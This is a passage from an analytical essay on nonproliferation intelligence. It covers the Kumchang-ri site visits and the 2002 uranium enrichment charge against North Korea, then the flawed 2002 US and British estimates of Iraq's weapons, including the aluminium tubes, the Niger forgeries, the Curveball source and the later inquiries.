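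The leak nevertheless put the agreement at risk. At the end of August North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan, and members of Congress threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil. Congress eventually provided $35 million on the condition that the president certify that North Korea was doing no nuclear work outside the agreement. He could hardly certify this without knowing what was under the mountain.

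### What the visits cost and what they settled

The first talks on access failed in November 1998. North Korea wanted $300 million to open the site, but American officials refused to pay for an inspection. The bargaining lasted four rounds. On 16 March 1999, North Korea invited an American team to come in May and agreed to further visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. The United States promised a pilot project to improve potato production.

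Washington insisted that its food aid was a separate, humanitarian matter, though few critics believed this. It gave 600,000 tons in 1999, which NTI values at about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first demanded. The visit probably cost less than that, because the United States had given 500,000 tons the year before without seeing the site. If it would have given that much again anyway, the visit added 100,000 tons, worth about $50 million at NTI's valuation.

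Fourteen Americans examined the site from 20 to 22 May 1999. According to the State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, going through them several times at their own pace. They found almost nothing but bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

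Empty tunnels alone would have proved little. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* noted sceptics' argument that the North Koreans might have removed something before the visit, because satellites had seen extra vehicles and people. But the North Koreans could not have changed the shape of the chambers in a few weeks. American experts compared the team's measurements with what a nuclear plant would need. They concluded that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor of the Yongbyon type and poorly designed for a reprocessing plant. It contained neither kind of plant, finished or under construction.

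The experts added that the tunnels could house such a plant after substantial modification, which made the right to return valuable. The U.S. State Department (2000) reported that a second team went in May 2000 and found the tunnels unchanged and still empty. Nobody established what they were for. North Korean officials had described the site first as a food store and later as a national security facility. NTI also relays a defector's claim that the site vented fumes from a uranium mill 30 kilometres away, but the claim came from a translated Chinese interrogation report and fits poorly with the two teams' accounts of unfinished, empty tunnels.

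The first visit took place about nine months after the leak. The delay was tolerable because analysts had estimated that the suspected plant would take two to six years to complete. Waiting that long would have been too risky if North Korea had already held separated plutonium at the site, since it could have moved the material or made it into weapons within days.

North Korean state media said its openness had put the United States in "an embarrassing position". The embarrassment did less harm than leaving the suspicion unchecked would have. The visit helped the administration meet Congress's conditions for the oil money. Within days of the visit, William Perry, the former defence secretary whom President Clinton had put in charge of North Korea policy, went to Pyongyang. That September North Korea agreed to suspend its long-range missile tests.

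### The uranium charge of October 2002

A bomb can use highly enriched uranium instead of plutonium. Engineers can make this uranium by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges to concentrate the isotope that fissions. Enrichment needs no reactor, and a centrifuge plant is easier to hide than one. North Korea had promised in a 1992 declaration with South Korea not to have enrichment facilities, and the Agreed Framework committed it to carrying out that declaration. Having even a small enrichment plant would have broken its promise.

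The main evidence was procurement. Albright (2007), a physicist who heads a Washington institute that studies secret nuclear programmes, drew on interviews with American, South Korean, Chinese and Japanese officials in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*. He reported that the most important evidence was North Korea's attempts, some successful, to buy thousands of aluminium tubes from Germany and Russia. The tubes fitted the outer casing of the P-2 centrifuge. North Korea had also obtained about 20 centrifuges from Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology to several states.

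The centrifuges from Khan showed that North Korea was interested in enrichment. The tubes suggested a much larger effort, but they were easy to buy. North Korea might have stored them for a plant it could not build, started a plant and given up, or bought them for another country, as one European intelligence agency believed at the time. A large plant would also have needed many sensitive parts that North Korea probably could not make, and Albright found no evidence that it had bought them in large numbers.

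In early October 2002 American diplomats led by James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Discloses Secret Nuclear Arms Program* gives the American account, in which the North Koreans first denied the charge and a senior official then acknowledged the programme "and more". North Korea's Foreign Ministry later said it had only told Kelly that the country was entitled to nuclear weapons and even more powerful ones. The phrase "and more" could have come from either statement. A former senior American official told Joel Wit, who had worked on the Agreed Framework at the State Department, that the admission was less clear-cut in the transcript than in later retellings. Nobody has reported that the North Koreans admitted to building a large plant.

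American officials then made increasingly specific claims about such a plant. The table compares these claims with the plant North Korea showed visitors eight years later.

| Source | When the plant would be or was finished | Bombs' worth of uranium a year |
|---|---|---|
| CIA fact sheet for Congress, November 2002 | "As soon as mid-decade" | Two or more |
| Officials speaking to the press, late 2002 | End of 2003 | Up to six |
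| Plant seen by Hecker, November 2010 | A few days before the visit, by the North Korean account | One or two, if reconfigured for weapons |

The fact sheet claimed "clear evidence" that construction had begun. According to Albright, neither the CIA nor the administration publicly mentioned any uncertainty or alternative explanation. That autumn, CIA analysts were drawing a similar conclusion about Iraq from aluminium tubes, and that conclusion was wrong.

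### The end of the freeze

The agreement fell apart in under three months. In November the consortium suspended the oil shipments. In December North Korea announced it would restart Yongbyon and expelled the IAEA's inspectors. It withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. Pollack (2003), in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*, blames both governments for the collapse and notes that American policy makers were preoccupied with a possible war in Iraq. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reported that Bush administration officials admitted the intensity of North Korea's moves surprised them.

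North Korea restarted the reactor and later claimed to have extracted the plutonium from all 8,000 stored fuel rods. By late 2004 American officials thought it had probably processed most or all of them. In October 2006 it tested a plutonium bomb. Before the freeze it had made enough plutonium for perhaps two weapons, and by 2010 a leading American estimate was enough for four to eight. *U.S. admits doubts on Korea arms* quotes Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, blaming the administration for "a fourfold increase" in North Korea's weapons. His figure was near the top of the range, and he left out North Korea's own responsibility for processing the rods.

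The uranium plant was years from completion even by the CIA's estimate. The fuel rods were already in storage, monitored by inspectors, and North Korea needed only months to turn them into bomb material. The dispute over the plant thus removed the controls on the fuel rods, which were the more immediate and certain threat.

### Lower confidence in 2007, a working plant in 2010

In February 2007, shortly after North Korea and five other governments reached a new nuclear agreement in Beijing, Senator Reed asked Joseph DeTrani, the senior intelligence official for North Korea, about the uranium programme. DeTrani replied that the agencies had had "high confidence" that North Korea was buying what a production-scale programme would need, but now had only "mid-level" confidence that the programme still existed, as NPR's *U.S. Hedges Intel Estimate on N. Korean Uranium* (2007) reported. Many took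 this as a retreat from the whole charge.

The retreat was narrower than that, because one level of confidence applied to past purchases and the other to current activity. DeTrani soon clarified that every agency had at least moderate confidence that the effort was continuing, according to Space War's *Spy Agency Defends Intelligence On North Korea Nuclear Program*. But moderate confidence that a programme continued was far weaker than "clear evidence" that construction of a plant had begun. That December the Congressional Research Service (2007) wrote that intelligence officials did not know where the programme was.

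On 12 November 2010 North Korea showed its enrichment plant to three visitors from Stanford University, among them Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Hecker writes in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) that he had expected a few small groups of centrifuges but saw a modern hall that, his hosts told him, held 2,000. They said the plant made low-enriched fuel for a new power reactor. He calculated that, at the stated capacity, it could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year if the North Koreans rearranged the machines. He could not confirm that the plant was running.

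Hecker's hosts said the machines had aluminium casings and rotors made of alloys containing iron. He concluded that they were most likely P-2s, the type the tubes had fitted. The American analysts had therefore probably identified the right kind of machine in 2002.

But this was not the plant that the CIA had described. The hall was in a building that Hecker had visited in February 2008, when it was a disused factory for reactor fuel, and the North Koreans said they had begun converting it in April 2009. They could hardly have installed 2,000 working centrifuges in about eighteen months without earlier practice elsewhere. Crail's *N. Korea Judged to Have More Enrichment Sites* reported that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, made a similar inference in February 2011 and thought other sites were likely. One candidate is an aircraft plant at Kusong, in the same area as Kumchang-ri.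 In 2016 an institute said the plant may have held up to 300 centrifuges early on, according to The Korea Times (2026).

North Korea was cheating in 2002, but the accusation was exaggerated, because the evidence did not show that it had got nearly as far as the CIA claimed. The claim may still turn out to be more accurate than the evidence for it suggested. In 2018 outside analysts publicly identified a site at Kangson, near Pyongyang, as a suspected secret enrichment plant. Satellite images date its main building to the early 2000s, but they cannot show whether it held centrifuges then. The sceptics also made mistakes. Albright wrote in 2007 that a large plant "likely does not exist", which may have been true at the time, but by January 2011 he and a colleague thought North Korea had done better than Iran in less time. On all six of Hecker's previous trips, North Korean officials had denied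 having any enrichment programme.

### Was confrontation the right response?

Those who favour tough enforcement hold that North Korea would have cheated on any agreement. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, argue that the United States turned from threats to inducements after 1994, and that Kim Jong Il sought compromise when he faced a military threat, but only temporarily. The dates give them some support, since Hecker believes that North Korea stepped up its uranium work through its dealings with Khan in the 1990s, while it was receiving the oil. Its full cooperation at Kumchang-ri was therefore not evidence that it was honest elsewhere.

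Supporters of engagement reply that North Korea was playing tit-for-tat, cooperating when Washington kept its promises and retaliating when Washington did not, as an essay for the Arms Control Association argued. The United States and its partners had indeed fallen behind. Oil deliveries ran late, and by August 1998 industry sources thought the two reactors could not be ready before 2005. These delays can explain why North Korea restarted Yongbyon openly, but they do not explain the secret centrifuges well, since retaliation can only change an opponent's behaviour if the opponent knows about it. The centrifuges look more like insurance in case the agreement failed.

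I think the United States was right to bring up the uranium programme and wrong to let the plutonium freeze collapse over it. A History News Network essay cites American intelligence estimates that without the freeze North Korea could by then have been making 30 bombs' worth of plutonium a year. Even if the real figure was much lower, a partial agreement that kept the rods in storage was worth having. The Bush administration could have kept the oil flowing while it demanded an explanation of the tubes.

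That demand might have achieved little. At Kumchang-ri the Americans had known which mountain to ask about, but in 2002 they did not know where the suspected centrifuges were. In 2007 North Korean diplomats told Albright and Wit that they would respond to written evidence about the centrifuges, but they still denied that any existed. Even if the United States had been patient, North Korea might eventually have obtained both kinds of bomb material, though probably later and with less plutonium.

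## Iraq's weapons and the 2003 invasion

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and already had chemical and biological weapons. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq five months later. Investigators later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its chemical and biological stocks at about the same time.

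### What Iraq had to give up and what it hid

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to surrender its chemical and biological weapons for destruction, along with any ballistic missile with a range over 150 kilometres. The Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to inspect for these weapons and left the nuclear work to the IAEA. The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation led by Sir John Chilcot that reported in 2016, notes that the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding measures.

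Iraq broke these obligations almost at once. The fullest account is the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, the first chapter of a 2005 report by a panel appointed by President George W. Bush and led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, had nuclear documents and equipment collected and hidden from the IAEA. Iraq admitted to a large enrichment effort in summer 1991, when the IAEA confronted it with evidence, but withheld many details until Kamil defected in August 1995.

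In 1995, UNSCOM showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use. Iraq then admitted that it had made 30,165 litres of biological agent before the 1991 Gulf War. US agencies had estimated up to 1,000 litres. In 1998, American tests found traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of Iraqi missile warheads, though Iraq still denied having put VX into weapons.

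The agencies had also missed most of the nuclear programme. In November 1990 they saw no sign of a coordinated effort to build a bomb and judged that Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium and had come much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected.

This earlier miss affected the analysts of 2002 in two ways. They began by thinking a renewed programme was likely, because Iraq had wanted these weapons and lied about them. Having failed to detect a large programme before, they also gave little weight to finding no evidence of one now, especially after Iraq's obstruction ended inspections in 1998. Suppose an analyst thought it 60 percent likely that Iraq had resumed a programme. Finding nothing would lower his estimate only to 51 percent if he believed his agency had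 a 30 percent chance of detecting one, but to 13 percent if he believed the chance was 90 percent.

The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq, but found that analysts had come to presume Iraq had weapons and in effect demanded proof that it did not. Analysts also gave too little weight to what had changed since 1991. Inspectors had spent seven years in the country and supervised the destruction of Iraq's main germ-weapon plant in 1996. As late as December 2000, the agencies reported that Iraq did not seem to have taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme.

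Saddam had put his weapons programmes aside but still hoped to revive them. The Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion, and according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of its 2004 report, he wanted to end UN sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons once the sanctions were gone.

### The estimate of October 2002

The Bush administration was already making its case against Iraq when Senator Richard Durbin asked, on 9 September 2002, for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Such estimates usually take several months, but the agencies produced this one in about three weeks. They judged in the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They also judged that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade, most likely between 2007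 and 2009 unless it obtained bomb material from abroad. But they wrote, "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs."

The table sets the main claims beside the dissents recorded in the estimate and the findings of the Iraq Survey Group.

| Claim | Main evidence | Recorded dissent | Finding after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Purchases of aluminium tubes | Energy Department (on the tubes); State Department's intelligence bureau (on the whole claim) | Programme ended in 1991 |
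| Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa | Reports of a deal with Niger | State Department's intelligence bureau | No evidence that Iraq sought any after 1991 |
| Iraq had mobile plants for making germ weapons | An Iraqi exile codenamed Curveball | None | No such plants |
| Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent | Gaps in Iraq's accounts; photographs of tanker trucks | None | Undeclared stocks destroyed in 1991 |
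| Iraq's drones were probably meant to spread germ weapons | Their capabilities | Air Force | Intended for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Iraq had up to a few dozen hidden Scud missiles | Gaps in Iraq's accounts | None | None after 1991 |
| Iraq had missiles that could fly beyond 150 kilometres | Flight tests | None | Correct |

The head of Air Force intelligence correctly concluded from the small size of Iraq's drones that their main purpose was reconnaissance. His predecessor in 1961 had defended the claim of a missile gap the longest.

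### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples when a foreign government seized a shipment. The tubes, which were 81 millimetres across, could have served as rotors, the spinning cylinders inside gas centrifuges, or as bodies for an artillery rocket called the Nasser 81. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought they were for rotors and called them "compelling evidence" that Iraq was enriching uranium again. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were for rockets.

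In 1996 Iraq had declared to the IAEA that it made Nasser 81 rocket bodies from the same alloy as the tubes, and those bodies had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center nevertheless judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA cited this as the view of the national experts on conventional weapons. The Center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. In September 2002 the CIA rejected an officer's suggestion to get the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, because the agency had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

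The case for rotors was weaker but had some support. All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge. The CIA pointed out that Iraq had once built aluminium rotors without much foreign help and might settle for an old design that it could manage. But the Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that rotors this narrow would enrich uranium at only a fifth to a quarter of the rate of Iraq's best prototype from before 1991. To make one bomb a year, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, more than any country seeking a secret bomb had ever run. Rockets, which armies fire by the thousand, were a more obvious use for that many tubes.

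The CIA's better argument was that Iraq demanded tubes made more precisely than a cheap rocket seemed to need. The Energy Department replied that inexperienced engineers often specify too much precision when they copy someone else's design. After the war, Iraqis told the Iraq Survey Group much the same. They said that their rockets scattered badly and that engineers had tightened the specifications in the hope of a quick fix, partly out of fear of their superiors. This left some questions unanswered, because just before the war Iraq was accepting rougher, domestically made tubes for the same rocket. But Iraq also had 500 tons of 120-millimetre aluminium shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better, and it was using them to make rockets.

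Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA called this a "cover story". Like most denials, the statement was almost no evidence either way, though if anything it slightly favoured innocence. Yet some analysts counted it as a sign of guilt because they reasoned that Iraq would invent a cover story only if it had something to hide, which meant that nothing Iraq said could have helped it.

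The agencies' agreement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme was also weaker than it looked. The CIA and DIA would not have reached that conclusion without the aluminium tubes. The Energy Department did not accept the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other signs, including attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines and the reports about African uranium. The other agencies thought the uranium reports too weak to use. Anyone who believed the Energy Department about the tubes and the CIA about the uranium would have had little evidence left for the conclusion. An Energy Department analyst later told the WMD Commission that his department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting."

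Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both parts of the argument. It found no compelling case for a comprehensive nuclear programme, though it believed Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep the skills and equipment needed to build them.

### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about uranium from Niger. One contained the purported verbatim text of an agreement to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of uranium ore. In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador with contacts in Niger, to ask about the alleged agreement. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no such contract. He also said that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which he took to mean uranium, but that he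 had let the subject drop because of the sanctions.

On 9 October 2002, days after the agencies finished their estimate, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of the supposed agreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned that they might be false. CIA analysts did not obtain the documents until months later, and in the meantime kept answering officials' questions as though the reports were sound. On 28 January 2003 President Bush said in his State of the Union address that the British government had learned that Saddam had recently sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa".

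When the IAEA received copies of the Niger documents from the United States, it saw immediately that they were forgeries. They had forged signatures and wrong official titles, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew its three original reports in April 2003, after the invasion had begun.

British officials never withdrew their claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. According to The Washington Times (2004), Lord Butler's review of British intelligence concluded in July 2004 that the claim was "well founded", because several sources indicated that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium. Butler added that uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. The Iraq Survey Group found evidence against this. The former head of Iraq's enrichment programme said that the visit was to invite Niger's president to Baghdad,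 and the group found a 2001 record of an Iraqi embassy turning down a Ugandan businessman's offer of uranium, citing sanctions.

The visit was real, so the British claim did not rest on the forgeries alone. But asking about ore would have been weak evidence that Iraq was building a bomb. Iraq already had about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA inspected annually, and it had no working centrifuges to enrich that uranium or any new supply.

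### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The claim that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile plants came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and refused the Americans direct access, but passed summaries to the DIA's human intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The service never tried to check whether he was reliable because it considered that the analysts' job. The analysts accepted his account because it was detailed and technically plausible.

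Before 2000, U.S. intelligence agencies had said that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002 they said with "high confidence" that it had them. They cited several sources for their claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants, but most of the evidence came from one source.

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What became of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | CIA judged his account fabricated in 2004 |
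| A second asylum seeker | 1, in June 2001 | Took back his story in October 2003 |
| A source supplied by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1, in early 2002 | Labelled a fabricator in May 2002, before the estimate |
| A fourth source | 1 | No plants of the kind he described were found |

The third source's story entered the estimate because the DIA had issued a warning about him but had not recalled his report. Analysts had to remember that a report came from a discredited source, because this was not always clear from the report itself.

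The number of Curveball's reports also made his claims seem corroborated. The president's daily intelligence briefing repeatedly covered the same subjects, and the WMD Commission observed that such repetition makes claims seem confirmed even when every item comes from one source. Analysts working on other subjects also relied on his claims. A CIA analyst said that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" the confidence about biological ones. Some allied services that vouched for Curveball were reading the same reports.

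Suppose that an analyst began at even odds that Iraq had mobile plants, and that each report was three times as likely to appear if it had them as if it did not. One report would raise his estimate to 75 percent, and four independent reports would raise it to nearly 99 percent. But a hundred reports from one man who made up his story should raise the estimate no more than the first did, because he would keep repeating the story.

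Warnings about Curveball began early. In May 2000 an American official who met him to look for signs of exposure to germ agents found him badly hung over and noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used to enter and leave one site. Analysts suggested it might be a temporary structure put up to fool satellites. A CIA memorandum for a senior official similarly treated the lack of evidence for the whole programme as a sign of concealment: "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden."

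In the autumn of 2002, a German representative warned the head of the CIA's European operations that Curveball might be a fabricator and had suffered a nervous breakdown. At a heated meeting on 19 December, one of the division head's deputies argued against relying on Curveball. She said the supposed corroboration proved only that he had been to the places he described, and that some of his knowledge could have come from published material. The biological weapons analyst disagreed and prevailed.

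The division head says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the evidence to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, and mentioned the problem to the director, George Tenet, on the eve of the speech. McLaughlin and Tenet deny this. The WMD Commission concluded that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, perhaps milder than those junior officials had heard, and that nobody passed them to Powell, who had spent days trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech.

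Investigators in Iraq later found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have seen an accident kill twelve workers. The CIA finally questioned him in person in March 2004. He could not explain the wall, and the agency recalled all his reports that May. American forces had also found two trailers in 2003 that the CIA publicly described as probable germ-weapon plants, but they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

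### The chemical stocks

The lower figure in the chemical estimate, 100 tons, came from Iraq's incomplete accounts of what it had made and used before 1991. The upper figure, 500 tons, reflected practical limits such as the size of Iraq's earlier stockpile and the number of weapons that could deliver the agent. The estimate did not rely on a single informant like Curveball. The agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" about the stockpile, but said Iraq had probably made much of it in the past year.

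Analysts based the claim of recent production mainly on satellite photographs. From March 2002 they saw increasing numbers of the type of tanker truck that had carried chemical weapons in the 1980s, moving to and from ammunition depots. They inferred that the trucks showed chemical weapons moving, then that movement on this scale meant Iraq's army had already received them, and finally that Iraq must have restarted production. If each inference was 80 percent likely given the one before, the conclusion was only about 51 percent likely, but the estimate did not account for this. After the war, analysts who re-examined one of the most suspicious sites concluded that they had been watching ordinary maintenance and supply. Tankers of this kind can also carry water or fight fires.

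Even the increase in traffic may not have been real. The United States more than doubled its photography of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2001 and 2002, and in March 2002 it began to cover some depots it had rarely photographed. If a tanker stands at a depot one day in five, ten photographs will show it about twice and twenty-five about five times, even if Iraqi activity has not changed. Not all the analysts knew that the coverage had changed.

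The supporting reports from human sources had obvious defects. One defector claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts dismissed this claim as absurd but used other parts of his testimony in the estimate. Another source described a castor oil factory that could make the nerve agent sarin. Castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, so analysts assumed that he meant a plant for both. Two analysts at the Army's ground intelligence centre later complained that their lower figure of 10 to 100 tons had been suppressed in the estimate. The WMD Commission rejected the complaint because the centre had passed up several chances to record a dissent.

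Iraq had accounted poorly for its chemical weapons. In July 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi air force document showing that Iraq had dropped fewer chemical bombs on Iran in the 1980s than it had claimed. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led the UN inspectors from 2000, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the discrepancy came to 6,500 bombs, holding about 1,000 tons of chemical agent. The following month he warned against jumping to the conclusion that the missing material existed. Poor record-keeping during a long war, followed by hurried and secret destruction in 1991, could produce the same gap as a hidden stockpile.

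### What the public read

Three days after they completed the secret estimate, the agencies published a shorter version. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, in its chapter *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, found the key judgements of the two almost identical. But the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), opened by stating as fact that Iraq "has continued" its weapons programmes, while the secret text began with "We judge that". The White House released parts of the secret estimate in July 2003, and an appendix to an Australian parliamentary report printed them, marking the words missing from the public version.

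According to the Iraq Inquiry, the public paper also said that all "intelligence experts agree" that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. It mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these specialists included the government's own centrifuge experts. The two documents had begun separately. The White House had asked for a public paper in May, four months before Durbin requested an estimate. When officials tried to make the two match, some cautious phrases were dropped from the secret version's summary as well.

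Britain had published its own dossier on 24 September. According to RFE/RL (2004), Butler found that its language, and that of Prime Minister Tony Blair, might have left readers with the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence than was the case". He also thought the dossier should not have included the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) reports that he criticised British intelligence for relying too much on questionable human sources.

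### The inspectors return

In November 2002, with American forces gathering in the Gulf, the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, and Iraq readmitted inspectors. Over the next sixteen weeks, Blix's teams carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. They found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no mobile plants, but they did find a few empty warheads for chemical rockets.

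The inspectors also found a real breach. Iraq's Al-Samoud 2 missile had flown as far as 183 kilometres in tests, 33 more than Resolution 687 allowed. Blix ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles. Iraq began on 1 March 2003 and had crushed about 70 of them by the time the inspectors left. The US estimate had been right that Iraq was exceeding the limit, but it had raised the possibility of a range of 300 kilometres.

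The nuclear inspectors concluded that the aluminium tubes were probably for rockets. On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his agency had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He also reported that the Niger documents were not authentic. He had correctly answered the two best-known nuclear charges thirteen days before the invasion.

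American and British leaders did not accept that this was enough. Iraq had let inspectors in only under the threat of attack, its scientists were reluctant to talk in private, and it had still not accounted for the missing bombs. Saddam also had reason to leave some doubt about his weapons, because he hoped to keep Iran uncertain. The two governments also argued that they could not keep an invasion force in the desert indefinitely.

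Still, the estimate itself put an Iraqi bomb at least four years away unless Iraq bought fissile material abroad. Blix told the Council on 7 March that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. In North Korea, the United States had waited nine months to inspect a suspected nuclear site inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Waiting a few months in Iraq would have been costly and left some doubt about chemical weapons, but it would have carried little nuclear risk. The inspectors left on 18 March and the invasion began on 20 March.

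### What the inquiries found

The Iraq Survey Group had unlimited access to search the occupied country. According to the Acronym Institute, its first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that he had found remnants of programmes, including secret laboratories with equipment suitable for weapons research, but no weapons. His successor, Charles Duelfer, published the final report on 30 September 2004. The Arms Control Association noted that he found no evidence for some American officials' suggestion that Iraq had sent its weapons to other countries. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he allowed a small possibility that some weapons remained.

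The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 old chemical munitions in Iraq, all made before 1991. Many were corroded but could still injure the soldiers who handled them. They were left over from Iraq's already known chemical weapons programme.

Defenders of the war turned to Saddam's intentions. President Bush said Duelfer's report proved that Saddam had kept "the knowledge, the materials, the means and the intent" to make weapons of mass destruction. The report supports the claim about intent and, to some degree, the claim about knowledge. But the Iraq Survey Group had found that Iraq's ability to restart its nuclear programme decayed steadily after 1991 and that its chemical industry was in poor repair. An intention to cheat after sanctions ended might have justified keeping inspectors in the country, but Powell had accused Iraq of already having banned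 weapons and active weapons programmes.

The official inquiries agreed that the estimates had been badly wrong. The Belfer Center's *Iraq WMD Commission* (2005) quotes the American panel's finding that the intelligence agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements. In Britain, the Butler review concluded that Iraq had no significant stocks of usable chemical or biological weapons, and perhaps none at all. The Chilcot inquiry also examined the decision to go to war. Presenting its report in July 2016, Chilcot said that the government had described the threat "with a certainty that was not justified", and that military action in March 2003 had not been a last resort.

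### Did politicians press for the answer?

The WMD Commission found that no analyst had changed a judgement under political pressure. Analysts told its staff that they had been overworked and closely questioned but had believed what they wrote. The Senate Intelligence Committee had unanimously reached a similar conclusion in 2004, as noted on the website for Douglas Feith's memoir, War and Decision. Feith was a senior Pentagon official at the time and had his own conduct to defend. The timing partly supports these findings, because the agencies raised their estimate of Iraq's biological programme in 2000, under President Clinton, when Curveball started talking. Several foreign intelligence services, which answered to other governments, also believed that Iraq had weapons.

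Critics, including the liberal monitoring group Media Matters (2006), have objected that the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. Its finding about analysts therefore did not clear the politicians who quoted them. The Senate committee examined that subject in a disputed 2008 report. It found that intelligence had generally supported what leading officials said about Iraq's nuclear work, but that the officials had not told the public how much the agencies disagreed.

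The other objection is that the commission defined pressure too narrowly. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) noted that a CIA analyst working in Iraq had to leave his post after he pressed for a reassessment of the chemical claims. The commission described such treatment as bad management, which Carnegie called "tortured logic". The case is damning, but it concerns the CIA's reluctance to admit a mistake after the war and does not explain why the agency made it in 2002.

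The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) distinguishes direct pressure, in which politicians bully analysts, from indirect pressure, in which they signal what they would like to hear. The commission's own evidence contains plenty of examples of indirect pressure. The senior analyst for the Middle East said his colleagues worked in a climate in which they expected war, though he did not think it had dictated their conclusions. CIA weapons analysts said that their managers rewarded work that fitted the consensus and discouraged work that did not. In a 2004 survey, 17 percent of them said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones. The figure for CIA analysts as a whole was 23 percent, so the survey does not indicate special pressure over Iraq.

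Officials can also distort intelligence by asking more questions about the answers they dislike. The commission considered such questioning legitimate if done in good faith. But if analysts must defend every doubt about Iraqi weapons and few of their suspicions, they will discard bad evidence of innocence sooner than bad evidence of guilt, even if no one lies. Analysts affected in this way would sincerely give the same testimony that the commission collected, so that testimony does not rule out the effect. Uneven questioning does not explain the failure to check Curveball, however, because that failure began before there was any plan for war.

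Britain's Chilcot inquiry found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier. It blamed the intelligence chiefs for not making clear to Blair that the evidence had not established beyond doubt that Iraq had the weapons. After Butler's report, Blair said, "No one lied, no one made up intelligence" (Los Angeles Times, 2004). By the distinctions used for other cases, the accusation was mostly mistaken when analysts wrote it and exaggerated by the time the public heard it. No official inquiry showed that the leaders knew it was false.

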